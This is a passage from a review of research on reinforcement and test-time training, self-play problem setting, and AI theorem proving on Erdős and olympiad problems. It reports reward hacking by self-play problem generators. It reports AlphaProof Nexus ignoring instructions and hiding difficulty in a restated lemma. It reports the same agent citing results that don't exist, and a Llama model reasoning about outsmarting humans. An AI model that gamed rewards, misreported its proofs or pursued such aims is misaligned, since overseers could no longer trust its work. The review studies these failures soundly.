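The formula also treats each problem separately, but a real model uses the same weights for all of them, so practice on one problem can make another easier or harder. Training that followed the formula exactly would never make a solvable problem unsolvable. If coverage falls in an experiment, the cause must be some difference between the formula and training in practice.

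### Base models catch up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested the reweighting view by giving models many attempts at each problem. They compared models before and after outcome training on mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. For mathematics, they used base versions of Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion weights, and a Llama model with 8 billion. They gave each model the same prompt before and after training, with no worked examples.

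The trained models did better with one attempt at each problem, but the base models overtook them on every mathematical benchmark as the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-weight base model solved about 9 per cent more of the problems than its trained counterpart within 128 attempts.

A made-up test with two problems shows how this can happen:

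| Model | Success rate on A | Success rate on B | Average score, 1 attempt | Average score, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 20% | 2% | 11% | 99.7% |
| Trained | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

After training, the model solved A reliably but no longer solved B, which it had occasionally solved before. Histograms from Yue and colleagues show a similar pattern, with more problems at success rates near 100 per cent after training, but also more at zero. In one training run, the score with one attempt rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent while the score with 256 attempts fell.

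A model given hundreds of attempts may guess the right number by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. On a set of school word problems, the base model and the trained model had each solved 25 of the hardest. At least one solution used valid reasoning for 24 of the problems the base model solved and 23 of those the trained model solved. The check was small, but the programming results support the same conclusion, and guessing is very unlikely to produce a program that passes every test.

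The base model already assigned fairly high probability to the trained models' solutions. Six different training algorithms gave similar results. Sampling 32 answers per problem during training instead of 8 helped slightly, but the base model still solved more problems when both models were given enough attempts.

By contrast, a 7-billion-weight model trained on DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts. Training a model to copy a stronger one, called distillation, can therefore widen the range of problems it can solve, but this requires a stronger model to copy. DeepSeek had used outcome training to make R1.

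For problems like these, Yue and colleagues' results count against the claim that search with a copying model can't reach what outcome training reaches, but not against the claim about how much computation the search needs. A person who asks a chatbot a question wants one good answer, and usually has no verifier to pick out the right one from 256. Someone looking for a new theorem or algorithm in a verifiable domain does have a verifier, so coverage matters more to them than the success rate of a single attempt.

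But people had already solved these problems, and the base models could often solve them within a few hundred attempts. Correct solutions to an open problem may be far rarer. Yue and colleagues also studied fairly small models, and they left open whether the trained models would eventually pull ahead with much more training.

### Better answers from the same weights

If outcome training only sharpens the base model's preferences, other ways of sharpening them should also work. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, found one that needs no training or verifier. It samples each complete answer with probability proportional to its original probability raised to a power above one, which favors answers the model was already likely to give.

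Lowering the temperature, as in the chess experiments, is a cruder way to sharpen a model because it adjusts probabilities one word at a time. Suppose a model can start a solution in two ways. The first start leads to a single complete answer with probability 40 per cent. The second leads to three different answers with probability 20 per cent each, or 60 per cent in total. Halving the temperature squares the probabilities of the two starts, which raises the second start's share to 69 per cent. Squaring the probabilities of the complete answers instead gives 0.16 for the first start and 3 × 0.04 = 0.12 for the second, so the first leads with 57 per cent. Karan and Du argue that sharpening whole answers helps with reasoning because it avoids openings that look promising but lead to many unlikely endings.

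A model can't list every possible answer to calculate these probabilities. Karan and Du's program writes part of an answer, picks a random place in it, and rewrites everything from there. It then compares the two versions and keeps the new one if it is likely enough, with some randomness in the decision. After enough rounds, the program produces answers with close to the sharpened probabilities.

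Karan and Du tried the method on three models with a few billion weights each. On 500 math problems, it nearly matched GRPO when each gave one final answer per problem. It beat GRPO on programming problems and general questions, neither of which the GRPO models had trained on. It also kept the variety of answers that outcome training tends to destroy.

This result challenges the claim about cost. The base model can apparently deliver much of the benefit of training without anyone checking hundreds of answers. However, the repeated rewriting takes extra computing for every question, whereas a developer trains the model once. The method also relies on the model's likely answers being right. On an open problem, where the most likely answer may be a familiar mistake, sharpening could make the model's answers worse.

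### Longer training and combined skills

ProRL, a 2025 study by Liu and colleagues, is the best-known reply to Yue and colleagues. As *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (2026) summarizes it, ProRL holds that outcome training does expand what a model can solve if it lasts longer and covers many kinds of problem. In ProRL's results, the trained model stayed ahead of the base model even with many attempts, according to *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026). (RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, another name for outcome training.)

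Other researchers have looked for new abilities in small artificial tasks, where they can control what the model already knows. One is Countdown, in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target, such as 3 × 5 + 7 to make 22. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) reports that such studies often find much better coverage after training, the opposite of Yue and colleagues' result. *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025) attributes the improvement to models learning to apply one operation to the result of another when they could already apply each separately.

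*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* defends this view with a theory about probabilities. In a simple version, a problem takes 20 steps and the base model gets each step right half the time, independently of the others. It solves the whole problem about once in a million attempts, so even 1,000 attempts give it only a 0.1 per cent chance of success. If training on shorter problems raises its success on each step to 90 per cent, it solves the long problem 12 per cent of the time, or about once in eight attempts. The base model could already produce each step, but the complete solution was out of reach of ordinary search before training.

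This example suggests that the two sides disagree less than they appear to. Training can produce what most people would call a new ability just by reweighting steps the base model already takes. Yue and colleagues tested problems that the base models could sometimes solve from start to finish, where this effect would be hard to see.

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) found gains and losses in the same training run. The researchers took problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts and gave the trained model 256 attempts at each. It solved a noticeable share of them, both in the kind of mathematics it had trained on and on a separate benchmark. As training continued, however, the model could no longer solve some problems that had been solvable before, and these losses increasingly offset the gain.

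Some of those gains may be luck. A model that solves a problem once in 500 attempts on average has about a 60 per cent chance of failing all 256 attempts, so the base model might have solved some of the problems in another 256. The losses are harder to attribute to luck because they agree with what Yue and colleagues saw.

Several studies from 2026 attribute the losses to how training treats rare successes. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) argues that sharpening helps on easy problems but can commit the model to a wrong approach on problems at the edge of its ability, where a small group of answers may not include a correct one. On this account, outcome training without outside help mostly reweights what the model already writes. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* agrees that base models sometimes overtake trained ones, but interprets this as training shifting success from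 some problems to others, rather than as a sign that the base model's abilities limit what training can achieve.

*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, from October 2026, goes further and argues that every gain in a model's success with one attempt comes with a loss in its success with many, so the dispute is still open. The evidence so far favors a mixed answer. Short training on problems a model can already solve mainly reduces the number of attempts it needs, and can make it lose some rare solutions. Training that starts with easier problems and builds up can make harder ones practical to solve. AlphaProof's results fit this second pattern, since its early versions could not match the final one even with far more search.

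### Retraining in the middle of a search

All of this concerns problems with known answers. The most direct test on open problems is to run the same search twice, once with a frozen model and once with a model that keeps learning from its attempts.

Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues built TTT-Discover for this purpose (*Learning to Discover at Test Time*, 2026). Like AlphaProof, it uses test-time training, but it doesn't train on easier variations of the problem, and its verifier gives a score instead of a verdict. The model was gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI lets anyone download. In each of 50 rounds, the model writes 512 candidate solutions, the verifier scores them, and training adjusts the model's weights. A full run costs about $500.

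The search picks earlier solutions for the model to improve, using nearly the same formula AlphaGo Zero used to pick moves. The main change is that it values a solution by the best result reached from it instead of the average, because the goal is one record-breaking program and the quality of the other attempts doesn't matter.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues changed the training for the same reason. Suppose three programs score 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2. GRPO would give them advantages of −1.22, 0 and +1.22. TTT-Discover first raises *e* to a multiple of each score, which widens the gaps between the highest scores. With a multiple of 20, the advantages become −0.95, −0.65 and +1.60, so the model learns to write more programs like the best one and fewer like the second best.

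They tested each part on a competition to write a fast kernel, a small program that runs on a graphics chip. The kernel performs an operation from AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures. Every version below generated the same number of candidates.

| Model | Each attempt starts from | Best running time (microseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained, favoring the best results | An earlier solution | 1,203 |
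| Retrained on average reward | An earlier solution | 1,986 |
| Frozen | An earlier solution | 2,061 |
| Retrained, favoring the best results | Scratch | 5,274 |
| Frozen | Scratch | 5,352 |
| Best human entry | – | 1,371 |

The model beat the best human programmer only when it was retrained, and retraining helped this much only when combined with search. Retraining without earlier solutions to build on improved the result by less than 2 per cent, while letting the frozen model build on earlier solutions cut its time by more than half. Ordinary training on the average reward also added little. These appear to be single runs, so the smaller gaps may not mean much, but the gap between 2,061 and 1,203 is large.

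TTT-Discover also set records in mathematics. It lowered the bound in Erdős's minimum overlap problem to 0.380876, from AlphaEvolve's 0.380924. The frozen model also beat AlphaEvolve, reaching 0.380906 with the best of 25,600 separate attempts. On the first autocorrelation problem, the best of the frozen model's separate attempts reached 1.51004, slightly worse than the human record, while retraining reached 1.50287. Retraining had almost no advantage on a biology task, cleaning up noisy measurements of gene activity, where TTT-Discover scored 0.71 and OpenEvolve with the same model frozen scored 0.70.

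Wang, Su and colleagues (2025), in *ThetaEvolve*, had earlier run a similar comparison with two much smaller models, each from three random starts. They let the frozen models run for longer to see whether extra search could make up for the lack of training. Each step below produced 512 programs, and the scores are averages over the three runs.

| Problem | Model size (weights) | Retrained | Frozen |
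|---|---|---|---|
| Circle packing (higher is better) | 1.5 billion | 2.350 after 200 steps | 2.099 after 600 steps |
| Circle packing | 8 billion | 2.63598 after 65 steps | 2.63595 after 100 steps |
| Third autocorrelation problem (lower is better) | 1.5 billion | 1.641 after 200 steps | 1.677 after 600 steps |
| Third autocorrelation problem | 8 billion | 1.521 after 65 steps | 1.549 after 100 steps |
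| Largest determinant (higher is better) | 1.5 billion | 0.481 after 100 steps | 0.492 after 300 steps |
| Largest determinant | 8 billion | 0.570 after 65 steps | 0.552 after 100 steps |

Circle packing involves fitting 26 circles into a square to maximize the sum of their radii, and the determinant problem involves filling a grid with 1s and −1s. The retrained models won every comparison except one, in which the frozen model needed three times as many steps to do slightly better.

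ThetaEvolve's models also seem to have learned something general. After training on circle packing, the smaller model made faster progress on the other problems too. Rewarding it only for writing its edits in the right format did not have this effect. As with TTT-Discover, training depended on the search. When every attempt had to start from the original program, a retrained model did worse than a frozen one that could build on earlier results, because a model almost never turns a crude program into an excellent one in a single attempt.

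### Written notes instead of new weights

A frozen model can also learn from its attempts by reading notes about them. In *Can Test-Time Memory Evolution Outperform Test-Time Training for Scientific Discovery?*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) took the searches from TTT-Discover and ThetaEvolve, removed the retraining, and added two sets of notes. One holds practical lessons, such as how to avoid an error that kept crashing programs. The other holds ideas that have raised the score, with descriptions of when each works. The model writes the notes itself, and before each new batch it picks ideas that might suit the program it is about to edit.

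With gpt-oss-120b, the notes beat retraining on all three problems that Liu and colleagues tried:

| Problem | Frozen | Retrained | Frozen with notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős's minimum overlap (lower is better) | 0.380945 | 0.380876 | 0.380862 |
| First autocorrelation problem (lower is better) | 1.50597 | 1.50287 | 1.50275 |
| Second autocorrelation problem (higher is better) | 0.9537 | 0.9591 | 0.9608 |

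With two smaller models, the notes also gave better results than retraining, including on the third autocorrelation and determinant problems. In the runs with Qwen3-8B, which has 8 billion weights, using notes took about 83 to 85 per cent less computation than retraining, even counting the computation for writing and reading them. Combining notes with retraining gave worse results than notes alone on both problems where Liu and colleagues tried it.

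This is the strongest evidence yet that retraining during a search is unnecessary, but the margins are small. Liu and colleagues took the retraining scores from the original papers and ran their ThetaEvolve comparison from only one random start. On Erdős's problem, the notes scored 0.000014 better than retraining. Plain repeated sampling from the frozen model in TTT-Discover's tests had beaten the frozen search in this table by 0.000039, so a gap as small as 0.000014 can easily come from luck or small differences in setup. They also didn't test the kernel competition, where retraining had made by far the clearest difference.

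Retraining might be worth more if the improvement lasted. *Evolution Fine-Tuning* (2026) points out that developers discard the new weights once the search ends. It instead trains a model on records of searches across 371 tasks, so that the model starts a new search already able to improve a program. The resulting models, with 2 to 9 billion weights, did better on Erdős's problem both when frozen and when retrained. Learning from these records is closer to imitation than to outcome training, although the examples come from machines.

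None of these tests on open problems used a model trained only to imitate people. OpenAI had trained gpt-oss-120b on rewards before releasing it, and ThetaEvolve's two models had either gone through outcome training themselves or been trained to imitate a model that had. Retraining on the problem at hand was therefore a second round of training, which looks useful in some cases and replaceable in others. Yue and colleagues tested base models on problems with known answers and found that enough attempts could replace the first round. None of these studies tried this on an open problem, where the base model's chance of success could be one in a thousand or one in a trillion.

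## Can a language model improve by setting its own problems?

Most models in the previous section practiced on problems that people had written. Even AlphaProof's 80 million Lean statements came from about a million human problems. A model that could set its own problems would never run out of them, and the problems could get harder as it improved.

AlphaZero got this advantage from playing against itself. Mathematics and programming have no opponent, so a system has to invent its own problems, and many of them are useless. Some have no answer, such as "Find the largest prime number." Others are too easy, such as 7 + 5, which teaches a strong model nothing. Still others are hard but have little value as practice, such as adding two thousand random numbers in one's head.

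### Absolute Zero's programming puzzles

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, trained one language model in two roles. The proposer writes small Python programs that become puzzles, and the solver tries to solve them. Suppose the proposer writes this program and chooses the input [3, 8, 8, 5]:

```
def f(numbers):
    return sorted(set(numbers))[-2]
```

The program removes duplicates, sorts the remaining numbers and returns the second largest, which is 5. In one type of puzzle, the solver gets the program and the input and has to work out the output. In another, it gets the program and the output and has to find an input that produces that output, so [5, 9] is as correct as the original input. In the third, it gets a short description and some example inputs and outputs, and has to write a program that also works on hidden examples.

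A code executor, a program that runs other programs, checks each proposal. The code must run without errors, use no software packages from a list of risky ones, and give the same output twice. Running the code produces the answer, so nobody has to supply it.

The proposer's reward depends on *s*, the share of the solver's attempts that succeed. The reward is 0 if *s* is 0 or 1, and 1 − *s* otherwise. If the solver succeeds in 2 of 8 attempts, *s* is 0.25 and the reward is 0.75.

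A puzzle solved once in eight attempts earns even more, 0.875, so the formula seems to favor puzzles that are almost impossible. But a puzzle that hard often defeats all eight attempts and earns nothing. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the average reward is

(1 − *p*) − (1 − *p*)^8

This is 0.07 when *p* is 1 per cent, peaks at 0.65 when *p* is about 26 per cent (roughly 2 in 8), and falls to 0.10 when *p* is 90 per cent. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (Wei, Sun and colleagues, 2025) makes the same argument about a similar reward.

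Zhao and colleagues started mainly from Qwen2.5 models, which Alibaba had trained on text and code. They supplied only one example, a program that returns its input unchanged, and they say the loop could have started without it. Training raised the 7-billion-weight coding model's average on standard coding and mathematics tests from 40.2 to 50.4. The best earlier model of that size, trained on about 57,000 human-made problems, scored 48.6. Most of the gain was in mathematics, although the model had practiced only on code.

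On tests resembling the training puzzles, a model with 3 billion parameters levelled off, while models with 7 and 14 billion were still improving after 200 training steps. All these scores come from one answer per problem, so they don't show whether the training created new abilities.

Training the proposer made only a small difference. In a test with the general 7-billion-weight model, Zhao and colleagues trained only the solver and prompted the current model for puzzles. The final average fell from 46.8 to 45.4. It fell more, to 43.8, when they stopped showing the proposer earlier puzzles and asking it for something different. Variety in the puzzles seems to have mattered more than carefully adjusting their difficulty.

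"Absolute Zero: Reinforced Self-play Reasoning with Zero Data" reports that a Llama model trained on problems it set itself sometimes wrote alarming reasoning, including an aim to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". The paper concludes that such systems still need oversight even if nobody has to write the problems.

### R-Zero and the majority vote

*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses voting to choose answers, because running code can't answer a question written in ordinary language. One copy of a base model, the Challenger, writes mathematics questions, and another, the Solver, answers each question ten times. The Solver's most common answer becomes the official one, whether or not it is right.

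The Challenger earns a reward of 1 − 2|*p* − ½|, where *p* is the share of answers that match the official one. The reward is highest, at 1, when five out of ten answers match, and it is 0.4 when two or eight match. The Challenger loses some of the reward if its question is worded like many others in the same batch. The Solver then trains on the questions with three to seven matches.

Huang and colleagues supplied no questions or answers. Their method raised Qwen3-4B-Base's average on seven mathematics tests from 42.6 to 49.9, while Absolute Zero's method raised it to 46.4. When the Challenger, which sets the questions, was left untrained, the average reached 45.0, so learning to set questions seems to have helped more here than in Absolute Zero.

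The improvement didn't last. A model with 0.6 billion weights peaked after one round of training and one with 4 billion after three, and both then got worse. The voting is a likely cause of the decline. VentureBeat reports that 79 per cent of the voted answers were correct in the first round, and that the share fell as the questions got harder.

Suppose the right answer is 15, but the Solver answers 12 five times, 15 three times and something else twice. The question earns the Challenger the maximum reward, and training then makes the Solver more likely to answer 12. An ambiguous question can also earn the maximum reward, because the Solver's answers may be split evenly between two interpretations.

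### Language games with a real opponent

In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) went back to games, where the opponent does improve with the learner. One language model plays both sides of tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker (a three-card version of poker) and a simple negotiation game, and the rules determine who wins.

After 400 steps of this practice, Qwen3-4B-Base's average score on eight tests of mathematics and general reasoning had risen from 34.0 to 44.5. A Llama model already trained to follow instructions gained only 2.0 points. Kuhn poker can't teach a model algebra, so the training presumably improved Qwen's use of mathematics it had already learned. Liu and colleagues found that its reasoning in the games used methods that also help with mathematics, such as working through cases one at a time.

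Training the same Qwen model to copy 25,000 games played by a larger model raised its average to 39.7, a gain a little over half as large as the one from self-play.

Even with a real opponent, the training was fragile. The first player in tic-tac-toe has an advantage, so a win from that side is weaker evidence of good play. SPIRAL therefore compares each result with the average result for that side in that game. Without this correction, models gradually stopped writing out their reasoning after about 200 steps. Training against a fixed opponent also failed, because the model learned to exploit that opponent's habits. These games are also small. Two perfect tic-tac-toe players always draw, so a model eventually has nothing left to learn from the game.

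### Inventing theorems to prove

In formal mathematics, the Lean proof checker can replace the vote. Dong and Ma (2025) designed *STP* to get past a plateau in expert iteration, where a prover that finds few correct proofs has little to learn from. Mathematicians often make progress by inventing exercises, many of them variants of known results. STP similarly uses a language model as both a conjecturer that proposes theorems and a prover that tries to prove them.

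*A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* (2026) explains that STP starts from pre-trained language models and trains the conjecturer to propose theorems that the current prover can barely prove. The conjecturer and prover cooperate, whereas most self-play theory covers games in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Results showing that self-play converges on sound strategies in those games therefore don't apply directly to STP.

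Lean rejects false proofs, but it accepts correct proofs of pointless theorems, such as 31 × 47 + 2 = 1,459. AlphaProof's practice problems had a purpose because they were variations on an olympiad problem that someone wanted solved. A system that generates conjectures without such a target needs another way to find worthwhile ones. *Discovering New Theorems via LLMs with In-Context Proof Learning in Lean* (2025) describes a similar loop that rediscovered a research-level theorem, but leaves finding deeper conjectures to future work.

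### Breaking and repairing software

Wei and colleagues, several of whom work at Meta, used self-play to train a model to repair software. They started with a 32-billion-parameter Meta model that had not yet gone through reinforcement learning. They gave it real software projects without bug reports or instructions for running the tests.

In one role, the model breaks the code and weakens the tests that would reveal the damage. In the other, it receives the broken code and the missing tests, and must make all the tests pass. Automatic checks confirm that the bug makes previously passing tests fail and that every changed file contributes to the failure. Before scoring a repair, the system restores the original test files so the model can't pass by editing them. A failed repair can become a new bug for the model to fix.

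Over 150 training steps, the model's success rate rose by 10.4 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified and 7.8 on SWE-Bench Pro, two collections of real software problems. Throughout training, it scored higher than a model trained on the same projects with human-written bug descriptions and tests.

The instructions for making bugs affected the results. When Wei and colleagues asked only for bugs, the model made trivial changes, such as setting a variable to 1 instead of 0. Asking it to remove large pieces of code worked better, and asking it to both remove code and undo past changes from a project's history worked best.

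As in Absolute Zero, adjusting the difficulty made little difference. Rewarding the model for hard but fixable bugs was barely better than rewarding it for every valid bug. Wei and colleagues suspect that a success rate measured over a few attempts is too noisy for the model to learn much from. But a model that kept making new bugs did better than one trained only on bugs saved from earlier runs.

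The scores below come from different tests, so they aren't comparable between rows.

| System | Starting model | Material supplied for self-play | Gain (points) | Did it last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero | Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | Python and one trivial program | 10.2 | Still improving after 200 steps |
| R-Zero | Qwen3-4B-Base | Instructions for writing questions | 7.4 | Declined after three rounds |
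| SPIRAL | Qwen3-4B-Base | Rules of three games | 10.5 | Continued over 400 steps with the correction |
| Self-play SWE-RL | Meta's CWM-sft | Real software projects | 10.4 | Continued over 150 steps |

### Why the loops stall

A Go program that gets better at beating itself usually gets better at Go. Wei and colleagues argue that this does not hold when one role sets problems for the other to solve, because the setter can earn the maximum reward while the solver learns nothing useful.

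If the setter gets the highest reward when a quarter of attempts succeed, it could write a test that passes at random a quarter of the time, and the solver's skill would make no difference. Banning random numbers wouldn't prevent this, because the test could calculate an unpredictable result from the text of the solver's code.

The setter can also stall learning with valid problems. If long multiplication is hard for the solver, the setter can add digits whenever the solver improves and never set any other kind of problem. The solver gets better at long multiplication until it reaches its limit, and then stops learning.

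These strategies are theoretical, and Wei and colleagues note that a setter may never discover the more elaborate ones. But similar problems have occurred. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) cites recent work that attributes the plateau in long self-play runs to a problem generator hacking its reward. *CS224R Final Report*, a Stanford student project, used the number puzzle Countdown. Its proposer converged on a single hard difficulty level, and the solver got steadily worse. The solver averaged 40.5 per cent, compared with 59.0 per cent for ordinary outcome training.

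Penalizing repetition helps, but a narrow set of problems can still look varied. Removing R-Zero's repetition penalty lowered its mathematics average by more than three points. *R-Diverse* (2026) points out that such penalties compare questions only within a batch, so the same questions can return in later rounds. The penalties also compare wording instead of the skill each question tests. "A car travels 120 kilometers in 2 hours" and "a printer prints 120 pages in 2 minutes" look different, but finding the speed requires the same division in both.

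Wei and colleagues recommend limiting self-play by basing problems on large and varied collections of real material and keeping the setter close to its original instructions. They also advise against using self-play alone to improve a model's ordinary language, because two copies of a model can communicate well in a language that people wouldn't understand. The gains from setting problems were seen in runs much shorter than AlphaGo Zero's 40 days of self-play, and nobody has shown that they would continue for nearly as long.

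### What "without human data" means

Absolute Zero and R-Zero are "zero" only in that nobody supplied problems and answers for the self-play stage. Their starting models had already learned from a vast amount of human writing, whereas AlphaZero started from random weights. Human material can also enter during self-play. For example, the system in *Dr. Zero* (2026) trains on its own questions but relies on an external search tool to answer them.

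How much self-play helps depends on the starting model. Absolute Zero's method raised the score of a Qwen coding model with 14 billion weights by 13.2 points, but that of a Llama model with 8 billion by only 3.2. Wei and colleagues argue that self-play without outside material can't take a model beyond its existing knowledge and the rules of its environment. They compare it to a person with only a Python interpreter, who could learn every detail of Python but not what real software projects contain.

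This limit is serious for software, which depends on what people want and how they have built things before. It matters less in mathematics, where a few axioms have endless consequences. *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* describes a prover called Minimo that started without even a pre-trained language model and learned by proving its own conjectures. People still have to choose the axioms, and a prover trained on no human mathematics could spend its time on true statements that nobody wants proved.

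## Have general language models overtaken the specialised systems?

AlphaProof could start on an olympiad problem only after experts had translated it into Lean. General language models, which are trained for many kinds of work and not just mathematics, didn't need this translation at the 2025 olympiad, a year after AlphaProof's silver-medal score. Two of them, from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, reached gold-medal level by writing proofs in ordinary language, though neither company had released its model, as The Indian Express' *Google DeepMind claims AI progress* notes. Lean can't check these proofs, so people had to grade them.

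Aristotle, a specialized system from the company Harmonic, also reached gold level that year. It combines tree search and a model tuned for proof search with a component that reasons in ordinary language (*Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification*, 2026). In *h1*, Moalla, Rammal and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Sol, a general model from OpenAI, a simple program for testing its attempts in Lean, and the model proved all six problems from the 2026 olympiad for about $8 each. AxiomProver, a system built for formal proof, also proved all six. Competition problems no longer separate the two approaches, so open problems are a better test.

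### AlphaProof Nexus

*Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov et al., 2026) describes a DeepMind system in which a general model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, directs the work and AlphaProof is an optional tool. The user supplies a Lean file that states a theorem and has `sorry` in place of the proof. The model fills in the file gradually. A version that compiles but still contains `sorry` is called a sketch.

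Tsoukalas and colleagues built four agents, which are programs that let a model act repeatedly and see the results. In the basic agent, the model edits the sketch, Lean returns any error messages, and the model tries again. If gaps remain when a session ends, the model adds a comment to the file about what it has learned, and the next session starts from that file. Many copies can run independently in parallel until one finds a proof.

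The second agent can also send a gap to AlphaProof, which returns a proof, a disproof or a failure message. A disproof shows that the model's plan depends on something false. The third agent doesn't use AlphaProof but stores sketches in a shared database, as AlphaEvolve does with programs. The full agent uses both AlphaProof and the database.

The database needs scores, and Lean can't say which of two unfinished proofs is closer to working. A cheaper model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, therefore ranks sketches in groups of seven by how clear, plausible and original they are, and the system converts the rankings into Elo ratings. It then picks the sketch with the highest value of

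*q* + 0.2 × √*T* / (1 + *N*)

where *q* is the rating rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, *N* is how often the system has already picked that sketch, and *T* is the total number of picks. This is AlphaGo Zero's formula without the network's move probabilities. After 100 picks, a sketch rated 0.9 that has had 20 of them scores about 1.0, while one rated 0.6 that has had only 3 scores 1.1, so the system works on the lower-rated sketch next.

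### How it solved Erdős problem 125

The mathematician Paul Erdős left more than a thousand open problems, which Thomas Bloom catalogs online. Problem 125 is about sums of two numbers, one whose base-3 digits are all 0 or 1 (0, 1, 3, 4, 9, 10 and so on) and one whose base-4 digits are all 0 or 1 (0, 1, 4, 5, 16, 17 and so on). The question is whether these sums make up at least some fixed positive share of the whole numbers up to *N*, however large *N* gets.

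They don't, because powers of 3 are sometimes close to powers of 4. For example, 3⁵ is 243 and 4⁴ is 256. The first list has nothing between 121 and 243, and the second has nothing between 85 and 256. Since 121 + 85 is 206, no sum falls from 207 to 242. One gap isn't enough to answer the question, but the agent found a way to use such near-coincidences repeatedly, thinning out the sums until their share drops as low as one likes.

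The model first wrote the main argument as a single step, which AlphaProof couldn't prove. It then split the step into smaller claims, including that some powers of 3 and 4 are close enough together for the argument to work and that there is a gap near them. After the model made several more edits, AlphaProof proved every claim.

### Nine problems out of 353

Tsoukalas and colleagues ran the full agent on all 353 Erdős problems that then had a Lean statement in *Formal Conjectures* (2026), a public collection of research questions. It solved nine, or 2.5 per cent. The list counts two parts each of problems 12 and 741 separately, so the nine results come from seven numbered problems. Both parts of problem 12 had been open for 56 years.

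Each solution cost a few hundred dollars, plus about $60 for AlphaProof, not counting the searches that failed. If each of the 353 searches had cost $300, the total would have been about $106,000, or nearly $12,000 for each problem solved. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's AlphaProof Nexus solves decades-old math problems* notes that the success rate is close to Terence Tao's earlier estimate that AI solves one to two per cent of Erdős problems, mostly the easier ones.

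When the agent failed, it had often moved the whole difficulty of the problem into one unproved lemma that restated the theorem in slightly different words, and it kept doing this even when its instructions forbade it. It also left some lemmas unproved on the grounds that they were known results, but Tsoukalas and colleagues found that those results didn't exist. A reader could easily miss either flaw in an ordinary proof, but Lean reports every remaining `sorry`.

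The agent also attempted 492 conjectures from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), a catalog of number sequences and their properties. Gemini translated the conjectures into Lean. To catch bad translations, the agent first had to prove that each definition gave the right opening terms. For the square numbers, it would have to show that the definition gives 0, 1, 4 and 9. It proved 44 conjectures that people then judged to be correctly translated and new.

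### Were the results new?

Perlavisión's *De Google DeepMind, llega una IA para las matemáticas* reports the system's appearance in the journal *Science* and objections from unnamed mathematicians and analysts. They say that several of the solutions already existed in the literature or answered reworded variants, and that people had to supervise the translation into Lean.

The point about variants is partly right, since Tsoukalas and colleagues label two of the nine results as variants, and Erdős never posed one of those two. The wording of two other problems also changed. Both asked about "density", which has several definitions, and the agent first found proofs for a reading that the mathematicians then decided was wrong. It also solved the corrected versions. The claim that some solutions were already known is harder to judge without knowing which ones the critics meant.

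Earlier announcements give some reason for suspicion. Spektrum's *KI-Beweis* (2025) says OpenAI reported in November 2025 that GPT-5 had solved ten Erdős problems, when it had found overlooked solutions on the internet. Ten days later, Harmonic announced that Aristotle had proved problem 124. Bloom replied that the problem had two versions and Aristotle had solved the easier one. Tao explained that Erdős had left out a condition in two of his three papers on the problem, and that without this condition the problem follows from a known theorem.

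### The simplest agent catches up

After the main run, Tsoukalas and colleagues tested the other agents on the nine solved problems. The basic agent, which had neither AlphaProof nor the database, also proved all nine. The full agent was two to five times cheaper than the basic agent on problems 125 and 138, but cost about twice as much on the other problems for which they give detailed costs. Giving the basic agent AlphaProof made it cheaper on problem 125 and one part of problem 12, but otherwise made little difference.

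The test favored the full agent because it included only problems that agent had solved. This makes the basic agent's nine out of nine more impressive, although it had 100 attempts at each problem. Nobody ran the basic agent on the other 344 problems, and it might have solved some that the full agent missed.

AlphaProof on its own solved none of the nine, although it ran without test-time training, which had helped it most on hard olympiad problems. The basic agent also solved none when smaller Gemini models replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro. Most of the system's ability therefore seems to come from the general model. Tsoukalas and colleagues say they chose the elaborate design because simple loops did poorly on competition problems when they were planning the project. They add that language models have improved a great deal since then.

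Moalla and colleagues, who did their work at Meta, pushed the simple approach further. Their program, h1, also lets a model edit a Lean file and read the errors, but adds tools for searching Lean's library and testing fragments of a proof. When Lean rejects a finished attempt, the model summarizes what it has learned and carries on. They compared h1 with AlphaProof Nexus on five Erdős problems, using Gemini 3.1 Pro throughout:

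| System | Success rate | Average cost per success |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof Nexus, basic agent, three attempts | 75.4% | $191 |
| AlphaProof Nexus, full agent | 76% | $317 |
| h1, one long attempt | 82.5% | $121 |

The table leaves out problem 125, where h1 failed in all sixteen attempts because Lean timed out. So the specialized parts of AlphaProof Nexus still help on at least one hard problem.

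AlphaProof had proved 50 of 100 research conjectures with known solutions, again without test-time training. DeepSeek V4 Flash, an inexpensive general model, matched that in h1 with a spending limit of roughly 30 cents per problem, and GPT-5.6 Sol proved 78. Moalla and colleagues also tried h1 on 236 targets listed as open, and it settled eight.

They see this as a case of Sutton's "bitter lesson", his 2019 argument that general methods that use more computing power eventually beat methods built on human expertise. But the design of the simple loop still matters. With the same small Gemini model and the same budget, h1 solved 69 of 100 undergraduate competition problems. Another simple program solved 18, largely because it made the model rewrite its whole proof after each round of errors. Instructions mattered too. On Erdős problems, one attempt with detailed instructions, including not to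 give up just because a problem is open, did better than six attempts with one-line instructions.

### Results in ordinary language

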